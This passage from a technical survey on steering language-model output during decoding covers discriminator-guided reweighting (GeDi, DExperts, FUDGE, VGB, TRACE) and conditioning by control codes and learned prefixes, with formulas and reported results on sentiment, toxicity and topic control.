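Comparing two codes also removes the influence of the training data's subject matter. Krause and colleagues trained models on positive and negative film reviews, then used them to continue the openings of book chapters. When the models generated the text directly with the positive code, raters thought 55 to 61 percent of the continuations resembled film reviews, depending on the training method. When the same models guided GPT2-XL, only 2 percent did. A word such as "cinematic" is likely after both codes,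 so the comparison does little to favor it.

When the target was positive, GeDi-guided text scored 3.65 to 3.85 out of 5 for positivity, compared with 3.53 for PPLM and 3.18 without steering. When the target was negative, GeDi scored 1.85 to 1.98 and PPLM scored 2.62. Generating a token took 0.095 seconds with GeDi, 3.116 with PPLM and 0.060 with GPT2-XL alone.

Krause and colleagues departed from Bayes' rule to get these results. They divided each text's log-probability by its length, which makes the estimates less extreme, and then raised the estimate to a power ω greater than 1:

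P(next token) ∝ P(base) × P(attribute | text so far plus token)^ω

GeDi also removes many of the tokens with low estimates. The strength of its steering therefore depends on several settings that do not follow from the derivation.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine language models without calculating the probability of the attribute at all. They fine-tune one small model, the expert, on text that has the attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text that lacks it. At each step, they add the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's:

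steered logits = base logits + α × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The DExperts formula is equivalent to multiplying each base probability by (P(expert) / P(anti-expert))^α and rescaling. If the expert gives "prefer" a probability of 0.04 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, the factor is 4 when α is 1 and 16 when α is 2. Under Bayes' rule, steering fades once the text is almost certain to be formal, because a good discriminator then gives nearly every sensible token a value close to 1. The DExperts formula has no such built-in limit. To protect fluency, Liu and colleagues discard the base model's least likely tokens before adjusting the rest.

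They compared the methods on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it was slow). They measured toxicity as the chance that Perspective API would rate at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Seconds per 20-token continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
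| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.334 |

The small experts had 124 million parameters and the base model had 774 million, so a weaker model can steer a stronger one. DExperts also reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from GPT-3 Ada from 51.5 to 11.1 percent, even though OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Training the experts on about 650 toxic comments took roughly three minutes and was enough to match GeDi's average toxicity.

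The difference was much smaller when people compared single continuations. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. The automatic measure shows a larger difference partly because it counts the worst of 25 continuations, while most single continuations of a harmless prompt are probably harmless even without steering.

The prompt also limits what reweighting can do. For prompts that the base model, GPT-2 Large, continued positively about half the time, DExperts made 94 percent of continuations positive and GeDi made 86 percent positive. For prompts that the base model had continued negatively in all 25 trials, DExperts reached 36 percent and GeDi 27 percent. When DExperts used only a negative anti-expert, with the base model as the expert, its figure on these prompts fell to 4 percent, so pushing a model away from negative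 text is not enough to make its output positive.

These rankings may not hold in other evaluations. PPLM did not reduce toxicity in this comparison, but Liu and colleagues had to retrain its classifier for a larger model and could not run a full search for good settings. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) tested 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, on shared datasets and averaged scores from three classifiers. The results differed substantially from the published ones and were mostly worse.

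The methods also scored closer together on a newer model. When Ashok and Póczos had people rate Mistral 7B's continuations for lack of toxicity, the averages were 6.48 out of 10 without steering, 7.22 with DExperts and 7.38 with FUDGE. The difference between the two methods was well within the 0.43 margin of error. As with positive sentiment, a written request to the instruction-tuned version did better, at 7.86.

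### Combining discriminators

A user may want an email that is both formal and short. If there is a discriminator for each attribute, the usual approach is to add both log-probabilities to the base model's:

log P(token | formal, short) = log P(token) + log P(formal | token) + log P(short | token) + constant

Every term also depends on the text so far. The formula assumes conditional independence: given the text so far and the new token, knowing that the finished email will be formal doesn't change the probability that it will be short. Suppose half of the possible continuations are formal, half are short, and none are both. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.25 chance of getting both, but the real chance is zero. Rescaling removes such errors if they change every token's score by the same factor, but they matter when they favour tokens that lead to one attribute at the expense of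 the other.

Yang and Klein relied on this assumption twice. For the couplets, they trained separate discriminators for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, which they expected to be roughly independent. For topics, they used a discriminator that predicts whether a given word will appear later in the text, and added up its log-probabilities for all N words on a topic's list. Since a text about space need not contain every space word, they multiplied the total by 4/N, as if asking for four words chosen at random. They acknowledged that the words may not be independent, and words on the same topic do tend to appear together.

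Discriminators can also differ in how extreme their scores are. If one gives scores from 0.01 to 0.99 and another from 0.4 to 0.6, the first can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of 99 and the second by a factor of only 1.5. The first will dominate even if the user cares equally about both attributes. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) notes that giving each discriminator its own strength would help, but the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

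In their experiments, controlling two attributes at once was less accurate than controlling either alone. They used Director, which adds a classifier to the language model as a second output layer, to control a reply's emotion and its dialogue act (whether it informs, asks, directs or commits to something). With Llama2-7B on conversations about services such as hotels and trains, accuracy was 65.7 percent for emotion alone and 40.9 percent for dialogue act alone. When they controlled both, accuracy fell to 59.6 percent for emotion and 23.9 percent for dialogue act, which is about what choosing among the four acts at random would give.

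### Varying the strength from token to token

Most of these methods use the same steering strength at every step. But after "I look forward", grammar almost requires "to", so pushing for formality can only make the text worse. Several words could follow "Your proposal is", which leaves more room to choose a formal one. Shin and colleagues developed ECO decoding, which varies the strength to account for this difference. It measures the model's uncertainty about the next token by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. In a small version of the dialogue model DialoGPT, average entropy was 3.04 for prepositions and similar words, 4.81 for nouns and 5.00 for adjectives.

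At each step, ECO decoding computes one entropy e from the base model's probabilities for the likeliest tokens and another from the discriminator's scores for the same tokens. Each entropy sets an exponent s:

s = 1 + 1 / (1 + e)

P(next token) ∝ P(base)^s(base) × P(attribute | text so far plus token)^(λ × s(attribute))

The exponent is 2 when the entropy is zero and approaches 1 as the entropy grows. The base model therefore has more influence when it strongly favours one token, and the discriminator has more influence when its scores clearly separate the candidates. Both exponents lie between 1 and 2, so the discriminator's weight relative to the base model's stays between λ/2 and 2λ.

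Shin and colleagues tuned λ for each method until the grammar score matched that of unsteered text, then compared accuracy. With FUDGE on the 176-million-parameter DialoGPT, ECO decoding raised accuracy from 77.0 to 81.0 percent for emotion and from 41.1 to 46.4 percent for dialogue act, and generation took 0.9 percent longer. With Director on the same everyday conversations, the gain for emotion was 2.9 points on the small DialoGPT but only 0.2 on Llama2-7B. Llama2-7B gained more in conversations about hotels and trains, especially when the researchers asked for both attributes, which raised accuracy by 6.2 points for emotion and 5.0 for dialogue act.

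These gains may not come from varying the strength. Before computing each entropy, the method divides the probabilities by a temperature and applies a softmax. Under the published formulas, a temperature of 5 would make the result almost uniform at every step, so the strength would hardly vary. Yet accuracy was 83.3 percent at a temperature of 5, compared with 82.8 percent at a temperature of 1. The choice of λ may therefore explain some of the improvement.

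Shin and colleagues also tried prompting Llama2 for the attribute, without a discriminator. In everyday conversations, this gave 76.3 percent accuracy for emotion, about the same as the 75.7 percent for Llama2-7B with Director and ECO decoding. Prompting did much worse when it specified both emotion and dialogue act, with accuracies of 58.7 and 29.6 percent. The far smaller DialoGPT reached 81.2 and 61.2 percent with Director and ECO decoding.

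## When the discriminator misjudges unfinished text

Token-by-token reweighting is exact only if every estimate equals the true value function, which is the expected score of the finished text if the base model writes the rest without steering. For a yes-or-no attribute, the value is the probability that the finished text will have that attribute. Summing over every continuation to compute it is rarely possible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations of just 20 tokens. In practice, a trained discriminator estimates the value.

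Any trained discriminator makes errors, and token-by-token guidance relies on it hundreds of times in a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives two small examples in which seemingly harmless errors ruin the result.

### Small errors in long texts

Suppose a language has three tokens, a, b and c, and the base model picks each with a probability of one third at every step. The target is text without c, so the right distribution gives a and b a probability of one half each. If the text so far contains no c and n tokens remain, its true value is (2/3)^n. Once a c appears, the value is zero.

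Now suppose the learned value function is correct except that it overrates any text ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The probability of picking *a* becomes (1 + ε) / (2 + ε), which is 52.4 percent when ε is 0.1. This bias is hard to notice at any one step, but the surplus of *a*'s grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length.

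Total variation distance measures how far the guided model's distribution is from the intended one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The distance is about 0.19 for texts of 100 tokens, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. For example, 23 percent of 1,000-token texts should contain at least 512 a's, but 78 percent of the guided model's texts do.

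None of these texts contains c, because the estimate for any text containing c is still zero. The method would therefore score 100 percent on a test that counted successes, but its output distribution is wrong. At 10,000 tokens, a text with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 85,000 times less likely than it should be. Similarly, steering with a discriminator that slightly overrates "therefore" might produce a long report that is formal throughout but uses the word too often. The method causes this overuse, which is not part of the target distribution.

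Generating whole drafts and discarding any that contain the letter c would give the right distribution, but it would take about 4 × 10^17 drafts to get one 100-token text. Because this is so slow, it is worth repairing guidance at each token instead.

In the second example, the estimate lags by one token. The base model picks two tokens, 0 and 1, equally often, but the target favours 1s, so the right distribution picks them 73 percent of the time. For each text, the learned value function returns the value that was correct before the last token. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is the same whether the last token is 0 or 1, so reweighting changes nothing and the model still picks each token half the time. A real discriminator could lag in this way if it cannot recognise a slang word until the word is complete.

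Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total error stays bounded, however long the text, if the estimates are consistent. Estimates are consistent when the estimate for any unfinished text equals the average estimate after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The estimates in the three-token example are inconsistent because, for a text ending in b, the average estimate after the next token is 5 percent higher than the estimate for the text itself. One way to ensure consistency is to train a second language model and build the estimates from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. A discriminator trained to predict the final score, like FUDGE's, is not guaranteed to be consistent.

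### Letting the program delete tokens

The late estimates in the second example do contain useful information, but it comes after the choice. Rohatgi and colleagues use it by letting the program go back. Their method, VGB, gives a weight to every possible move from the text so far and picks a move with probability proportional to its weight:

weight of deleting the last token = estimated value of the text so far

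weight of adding a token = P(token | text so far) × estimated value with that token added

Suppose the client email has an estimated 0.4 chance of ending up formal, but the average estimate after one more token is only 0.04. The last token has probably made a formal ending hard to reach, and VGB deletes it with probability 0.4 / 0.44, or 91 percent. With the late estimates, VGB deletes a 0 about 65 percent of the time and a 1 about 41 percent of the time, so it keeps 1s more often than 0s.

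VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. In the long run, the walk adds any given token to a text as often as it removes that token from the longer text, at a rate proportional to the longer text's base probability times its estimated value. A finished text has only one neighbour, the same text without its last token, so how often the walk visits a finished text depends only on that text's own base probability and score. If the final score is exact, as when a program checks for the letter c, errors about unfinished text affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

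The walk can take a long time. With perfect estimates, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for deleting one, so the walk goes backward as often as forward. Finishing a text of H tokens then takes H² moves on average, or 10,000 for 100 tokens, compared with 100 for ordinary generation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the number of moves needed to get close to the right distribution grows roughly with H² × (1 + ε)⁴. The walk may also stop on an unfinished text and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³. A small change to the walk brings it back to H².

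The condition on the estimates is strict. Standard training limits a discriminator's average error on text that the base model writes, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Steering can lead to texts that the base model almost never produces, and the discriminator may be badly wrong on these texts without raising its average error much. Rohatgi and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for estimates that are accurate on average over the target distribution. In that case, for most of the texts that VGB should produce, its probability of producing them is not too far below the right one.

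To test VGB on a language model, the team trained a small transformer on strings of balanced brackets, 80 percent of them square, and then gave it the start of a string, made up only of round brackets. The team sampled 3,000 completions with each method. No method could check a finished string, so all relied on the trained value function.

| Method | Correct completions | Different correct completions | Steps per completion |
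|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token reweighting | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

In this test, the discriminator's errors lowered accuracy and distorted the distribution. VGB fixed most of the damage but took 23 times as many steps as reweighting. Always taking the best-scoring candidate was more accurate than VGB but kept giving the same few answers. Adding momentum makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, which saves most of the steps.

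The team then compared distributions on 12 openings, chosen at random from unusual ones that the unsteered model completed correctly only 1 to 10 percent of the time. Each method could check its finished strings. The team measured how far each method's placement of opening brackets was from the correct pattern. The average error was 0.39 with reweighting and 0.25 with VGB, which did better on all 12 openings. With momentum, VGB was no better than reweighting. Plain VGB took 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for generating whole drafts and discarding the wrong ones. Discarding drafts has no error, so VGB has only a modest advantage at 17 tokens. The main reason to use VGB is for longer texts, where the number of drafts needed can grow exponentially.

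Another test asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a sentence without the letter "e", which it produced in only 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. The usual method forbids any next token that contains an "e". One result was a story about someone buying "two hamburgars", presumably because the model had already written the start of the word when it reached the forbidden letter. VGB can delete earlier tokens and try a different word. Even without a trained value function, it produced sentences that GPT-4o-mini judged more coherent than the usual method's over a wide range of settings.

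These tests used a version of VGB that the proof does not strictly cover, because it stops at the first finished text, which can bias the output. The discriminator's input also matters. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB was more accurate than reweighting if the discriminator received the average of the model's activations over all the tokens written so far, but not if it received only the last token's activations.

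*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that fill in tokens in any order. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the walk to continuous outputs such as images. It reports that errors in the estimates can slow the walk, and that the computation they require can cancel the gains when the budget is small.

### Scoring blocks of text

An older method reduces how often the program has to rely on an estimate. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a value function for a numerical reward, such as the length of a reply, and tried two ways of using it. One reweights every token:

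P(next token | text so far, steered) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × e^(λ × estimated value with that token added)

Here λ is the steering strength. The other method draws K continuations of several tokens each from the base model, keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and repeats from there.

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" compares two ways of training a value function. The first follows FUDGE and labels every unfinished text with the reward of the finished text. The second, CD-Q, uses the real reward only for finished texts. For an unfinished text, the training target is the average of the value function's current estimates after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. This spreads information about the reward backward from the ends of texts, and the training examples need not come from the base model.

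On PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, the block method with CD-Q needed only 6 candidates per block to lengthen replies as effectively as choosing the longest of 50 complete drafts, and it departed about as far from the base model. Length is unusually easy to score because a program can count it. When the target was a helpful and harmless reply, reweighting every token gave little improvement over the fine-tuned models used for comparison. Choosing between blocks helped substantially, though not as much as choosing between complete drafts.

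One reason may be that the estimates are noisy. Given pairs of complete replies, the two value functions picked the one that people preferred about 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model that had supplied their training scores and 50 percent for guessing. Shorter blocks also generally gave a worse trade-off between reply quality and departure from the base model. This may be because the program relies on the noisy estimates more often when blocks are shorter, although shorter blocks also give the value function less text to judge.

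Keeping the highest-scoring block can also go wrong, because the discriminator may have ranked it first by overrating it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) cites this problem as a reason to accept or redraw candidates at random, with probabilities based on their scores, instead of always taking the top one.

### Averaging over every continuation of a simpler model

TRACE, the method in *TRACE Back from the Future*, computes the expected attribute probability exactly, but under a hidden Markov model, which is simpler than the base model. A hidden Markov model generates text from a sequence of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it and determines the probabilities of the token at that position. Given the current state, later tokens don't depend on earlier ones, so a program can average over all continuations without listing them. TRACE trains the hidden Markov model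 once, on samples from the base model, and reuses it for every attribute.

The classifier must be simple too. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. The program works backward from the end of the text, where the expected product is 1:

expected product after state z = sum over next states z′ of P(z′ | z) × average token weight in z′ × expected product after z′

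For example, a model might have two states, with average token weights of 0.99 and 0.90, and never switch between them. With 20 tokens left, the expected products of the remaining weights are 0.99^20, or 0.82, and 0.90^20, or 0.12. If the text so far makes the first state 70 percent likely, the overall expected product is 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.61. TRACE multiplies this by the weights of the tokens already written and uses the result to reweight the next token.

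With TRACE, the chance that GPT-2 Large would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 25.4 to 2.6 percent, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5. On Gemma-2B, that chance fell from 23 to 2 percent. Generation took about 10 percent longer than without steering. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on pairs of better and worse texts also reduced the chance to 2.6 percent but made the output less varied.

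The comparison with older discriminators is less reliable. The paper lists 12.8 percent for DExperts, but that figure comes from the original DExperts experiments, where unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 52.0 percent. The unsteered score in the TRACE experiments was half that, so some of the apparent improvement must come from a difference in measurement.

TRACE also still relies on an approximation, now in the hidden Markov model. This model's continuations differ from the base model's, so its estimates are not consistent with the base model's probabilities and errors could still build up. Training the hidden Markov model on 10 million samples instead of 1 million lowered Gemma-2B's chance of toxicity slightly, from 3 percent to 2.

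Another limit is that the classifier scores each token separately, so it cannot account for word order or how words combine. The researchers adapted TRACE to 76 characters in about three seconds each, using roughly 300 questions and answers per character. When asked to define freedom in the role of Thor, the steered Gemma-2B wrote about Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god". The vocabulary suits Thor, but the passage describes his world from outside and does not sound like him.

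### Stepping in only when the text is likely to fail

All these methods can change a text that would have met the target anyway. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with a threshold. Their program draws a token from the base model and accepts it if the estimated chance of a safe ending is at least c. Otherwise it draws again, and if a whole batch of candidates fails, it takes the one with the highest estimate. Accepted tokens keep their relative probabilities from the base model. A 10 percent overestimate would slightly distort every choice under reweighting, but here it has no effect unless it moves a token across the threshold.

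With the true value function, there is a limit on how many safe replies the filter can disturb:

share of safe replies disturbed ≤ c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

Here p is the base model's chance of answering a given prompt safely. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, the limit is 0.43 × 0.11, or just under 5 percent. If p were 0.1, the formula would give 3.9, which is above 100 percent and so limits nothing. The guarantee is useful for attributes that the base model's outputs usually have, such as harmlessness, but not for rare ones. The filter also does not reproduce the base model's distribution over safe texts, since it treats a token with a 0.31 chance of a safe ending the same as one with a 0.99 chance.

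Estimation errors can break the limit, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c by testing it on a separate set of safe replies. The user sets an acceptable rate of unnecessary intervention, and in the experiments the actual rate stayed close to it. They compared the filter with three other methods that used the same value function, including a version of Controlled Decoding, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. At similar levels of safety, the filter's replies were closer in meaning to the base model's than the other methods' replies were, and they were about as helpful or slightly more helpful. The difference was largest on prompts that the base model had already answered safely, where the other methods made replies less helpful and the filter mostly left them unchanged.

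The evidence that the filter tolerates errors better than Controlled Decoding is weaker. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates and found that the filter produced more harmless replies in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was already ahead on all three datasets without noise. They had set Controlled Decoding to the weakest strength in their main experiments, while the filter's settings allowed it to disturb between 45 and 85 percent of safe replies. On one dataset, the strongest noise lowered the filter's share of harmless replies from 93.5 to 87.5 percent and left Controlled Decoding's unchanged at 79.5 percent. Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the value function's training data and judged the final replies, so the steering and the grading were not independent.

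## Conditioning the model on a learned prefix or control code

A discriminator has to score candidate tokens at every step, which slows generation, and its mistakes can affect the text. Conditioning replaces this scoring with training on examples of the attribute, which updates either the whole model or a few vectors placed before its input. Generation then runs almost as usual.

### Control codes

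To train CTRL in 2019, Keskar and colleagues put the control code at the beginning of every sequence and used the standard next-token loss, with the code c as extra context:

loss = −(sum over tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens, c))

Every later token can attend to the code. When prompted with "A knife", CTRL wrote a frightening scene when the code was "Horror" and a customer's praise for a kitchen knife when it was "Reviews". A user could narrow the request by adding a star rating to "Reviews". Some training pages began with their web addresses, so a user could make up an address to suggest a subject or date.

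The codes needed no human labelling because they came from the source of each text, but users can request only what some source supplied. When Dathathri and colleagues compared CTRL with their own method on seven topics, they found no matching code for two of them, military and space. Lorandi and Belz likewise found no code for world news when they retested CTRL on news topics. In that test, 41 percent of CTRL's texts were on topic.

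A control code also identifies a source of training text rather than an attribute. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces CTRL's "Opinion" and "Thought" codes to one Reddit forum each. Text generated with the "Opinion" code therefore also takes on the subjects and habits of its forum.

### Training keys and values instead of the model

Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in January 2021, leaves the model's weights alone. It adds to the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens, which PPLM alters during generation. In each layer, the current position produces a query, and the match between the query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value the layer uses. Prefix-tuning puts a few extra keys and values at the front of the list in every layer:

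keys = [prefix keys; text keys]

values = [prefix values; text values]

Training changes only these extra vectors. Each of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per position, so one prefix position holds 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 trained numbers. For one task, Li and Liang used about 250,000 numbers, or roughly five positions, with a model of 345 million parameters.

The effect on a single attention head is a weighted average:

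new output = (1 − λ) × output from the text + λ × output from the prefix

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose a head gives "Do" three times as much weight as "you". If the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.5 for the prefix, 0.375 for "Do" and 0.125 for "you", so the ratio between the two words is still three to one. Within a layer, a prefix can add information and dilute the text, but it cannot change how much the head attends to one word of the text relative to another. It can change this indirectly in later layers, which compute their queries and keys from activations that the prefix has already changed.

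Training uses the next-token loss on the desired outputs. Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller matrix with a large neural network, and kept only the prefix after training. When they had few examples, initializing the prefix with the activations of real words also helped.

A prefix slows generation only slightly because it adds just a few entries to the stored keys and values and requires no second model or gradient computation. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, measured 0.51 seconds per text for GPT-2 Medium alone and 0.64 with a prefix, compared with 0.96 for GeDi and 11.2 for PPLM. One copy of the model can also serve many users at once, each with a different prefix.

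Li and Liang tested prefixes on two tasks, describing tables of data and summarising news. On tables about restaurants, GPT-2 Medium scored 69.7 BLEU with a prefix and 68.2 with full fine-tuning. On a second table dataset, the prefix scored 45.6 on subjects missing from the training data, and fine-tuning scored 27.7. Fine-tuning was better for summaries. On a measure of overlap with human summaries, BART scored 37.25 when fine-tuned and 35.05 with a prefix similar in size, relative to the model, to those used for tables.

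Performance also depends on where the vectors enter the model. When Li and Liang trained ten vectors only at the input and let the model compute the activations in later layers, the restaurant score fell from 69.7 to 62.2.

A description of a table must contain the right name, price and location. These details come from the table, which is different each time, while the prefix only determines what the model does with them. A single fixed prefix cannot set the length to 40 words for one email and 60 for the next.

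### Training opposing values together

A prefix trained only on positive reviews learns everything that makes positive reviews likely, including whatever they share with negative ones. Qian and colleagues therefore trained the prefixes for all values of an attribute together and added a second term to the loss:

loss = 0.8 × next-token loss − 0.2 × log [P(text | correct prefix) / sum of P(text | each prefix)]

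GeDi uses the ratio in brackets as a discriminator during generation, but here it affects only training. If a positive review is three times as likely with the positive prefix as with the negative one, the ratio is 0.75. Making the review nine times as likely raises the ratio to 0.9 and lowers the loss. As in GeDi, words that are equally likely with either prefix cancel out.

Qian and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on GPT-2 Medium. The figures are percentages, and lower is better only for toxicity.

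| Target | No steering | Separate prefixes | Contrastive prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8 | 65.1 | 79.9 |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2 | 75.5 | 83.3 |
| One of 4 news topics | 25.0 | 85.5 | 91.6 |
| One of 14 encyclopedia topics | 7.2 | 56.5 | 90.3 |
| Toxicity | 57.4 | 51.7 | 21.7 |

Contrastive training helped most with toxicity and with the longer list of topics. Qian and colleagues explain that detoxification requires avoiding certain words, which a prefix trained only to imitate harmless comments never learns to identify. The method also needed little data. With 24 labelled examples per topic, 80.6 percent of texts matched the requested encyclopedia topic.

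Human judges saw smaller advantages. When asked which of several texts best matched a news topic, they chose GeDi's text 49 percent of the time and the contrastive prefix's 34 percent. For sentiment, they chose the contrastive prefix's text 34 percent of the time and text from a plain written prompt 29 percent.

### Choosing a prefix for each input

In *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, Clive, Cao and Rei (2021) train one general prefix for the task and a separate control prefix for each value of an attribute. For each input, the program looks up the control prefix for the requested value and places it before the general prefix.

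One of their tasks was simplifying sentences with BART. They controlled four properties, including the length of the output relative to the original, which they divided into steps of 0.05, so requests for 72 percent and 74 percent of the original length use the same prefix. The method learns a separate prefix for each step from examples, although the prefixes for neighbouring lengths turned out to be similar.

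The method scored 43.58 on SARI, a standard measure of simplification that compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with human choices. Ordinary prefix-tuning scored 40.12, and a fully fine-tuned BART with the same four controls scored 43.63. The method nearly matched fine-tuning while adding only 1.8 percent to the number of parameters.

These scores don't show that the outputs had the requested lengths. Clive and colleagues picked the length setting that worked best on validation data, and they cite earlier work that attributes most of the benefit of such controls to matching the typical length of the test answers. When the task was turning data into text and the control was the data's subject or source, the gains over ordinary prefix-tuning were under one BLEU point.

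### When the prefix learns the corpus

Like a fine-tuned model, a prefix learns whatever its training examples have in common besides the intended attribute, because it is trained with a next-token loss to predict all of the text. More training or a larger prefix would only make it imitate those examples more closely.

Zhang and Song (2022) measured this on GPT-2 Large in *DisCup*. They trained input vectors on positive and negative film reviews, then had the model continue openings from ordinary web pages. Words typical of film reviews appeared in 70 percent of the positive continuations and 57 percent of the negative ones. With PPLM, which does not imitate a corpus, the figure was 3.5 percent.

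Their method, DisCup, uses the reviews only as contexts. At each point in a review, the unsteered model proposes its likeliest next tokens, and a discriminator scores how well each one, c, suits the attribute. The scores become two sets of weights, s(c) for suitable tokens and s′(c) for unsuitable ones, and training minimises:

loss = −(sum of s(c) × log P(c | text so far, prefix)) − (sum of s′(c) × log(1 − P(c | text so far, prefix)))

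The prefix therefore learns to choose among the model's own candidates for the next word instead of copying the reviewer's. The discriminator is not needed after training, but generating 20 tokens takes 0.94 seconds instead of 0.78.

With DisCup, film words appeared in about 3 percent of continuations, though this count would not detect a reviewer's tone or sentence structure. DisCup also improved control, raising the share of neutral openings that the model continued positively from 78 percent with ordinary training to 95 percent, and the share of negative openings from 41 to 65 percent. The grading classifier and the discriminator both learned from the same collection of film reviews, which may inflate these figures, but human raters also scored DisCup higher for sentiment, at 7.8 against 5.3.

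Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, tried to subtract the corpus during generation. They trained a specific prefix on, say, positive reviews and a general prefix on all the reviews, then combined the logits from the two:

steered logits = α × specific logits − (α − 1) × general logits

Suppose α is 2, and "film" has a logit of 5 with both prefixes, while "wonderful" has 3 with the specific prefix and 1 with the general one. The logit for "wonderful" rises to 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, while "film" stays at 2 × 5 − 5 = 5. The formula strengthens words specific to the attribute without removing the boost that both prefixes gave to film vocabulary. Adding the difference between the two prefixes' logits to the unsteered model's logits, as DExperts does with its two models, would cancel that boost.

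The results on GPT-2 Medium fit this account. Sentiment accuracy rose from 71.9 to 80.3 percent, or to 89.0 percent when the specific prefixes were contrastive. To measure leakage, Ma and colleagues used a news classifier that labels nearly all film reviews as science and technology. They calculated how far the share of generated texts with that label was from 50 percent. The distance was 27 points without steering, 41 with an ordinary prefix and 35 with a focused one. If all three shares were on the same side of 50, the focused prefix removed a little under half of the leakage that the ordinary prefix added. One sample still began "The last time I saw this film". Generation also took nearly twice as long, because the model has to run once with each prefix.

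DisCup removed more of the corpus's influence in its own test, although the two studies measured leakage differently. Zhang and Song acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to fine-grained tasks such as describing a table. Prefixes now have a good record on coarse attributes, although *LiFi* (2024), a paper on a competing method, describes them as efficient but lacking in control strength. In Lorandi and Belz's retest, two prefix-based systems had the best sentiment scores, Prior CTG with 92.6 percent and DisCup with 91.5 percent. Prior CTG also led on topic, with 84.3 percent. However, the topic classifiers were all trained on one collection of news articles, so a prefix could score well by reproducing the style of those articles rather than by keeping to the topic.

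### Forty numerical targets at once

*LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri) is the strongest case for fine-grained control by conditioning. It gives a model numerical targets for 1 to 40 linguistic attributes, including the number of words, clauses and proper nouns, the average number of words per sentence, and the ages at which people typically learn the words. A target can be as specific as 12.5 words per sentence.

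The model receives the targets as follows:

1. A program expresses each target as a number of standard deviations above or below the average in the training data.
2. An encoder turns each number into a vector and adds another vector that identifies the attribute.
3. A small two-layer transformer combines the vectors, which lets the encoder take account of relations between attributes, and reduces them to one vector.
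4. The model adds this vector to the embedding of the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that comes before every text.

All later tokens can attend to that marker, much as they would to a control code. But the encoder accepts any number, so it doesn't need a separate prefix for each step of a scale. Adding the vector to every token instead gave an error almost four times as large and ruined the text.

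Users will rarely set all 40 targets, so training hides some of them at random. The share x that it hides in each example follows a truncated power law:

p(x) = 5 / (1 − 2⁻⁵) × 1 / (1 + x)⁶, for x between 0 and 1

Under this formula, about 75 percent of examples have less than 30 percent of their attributes hidden, and about 10 percent have more than half hidden. The model therefore trains mostly on long lists of targets, with some short ones. This reduced the control error to 0.90, from 1.01 with no hiding and 1.13 when 30 percent of the attributes were always hidden.

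Control error is the average squared distance from the target, in standard deviations. Elgaar and Amiri set the targets by measuring the attributes of real texts that the model had not seen. The main tests used OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, except for the written prompts, which were tested on Llama 3.1 70B. PTG, the closest competitor, also conditions a fine-tuned model on a learned representation of the targets.

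| Method | 1 attribute | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.96 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
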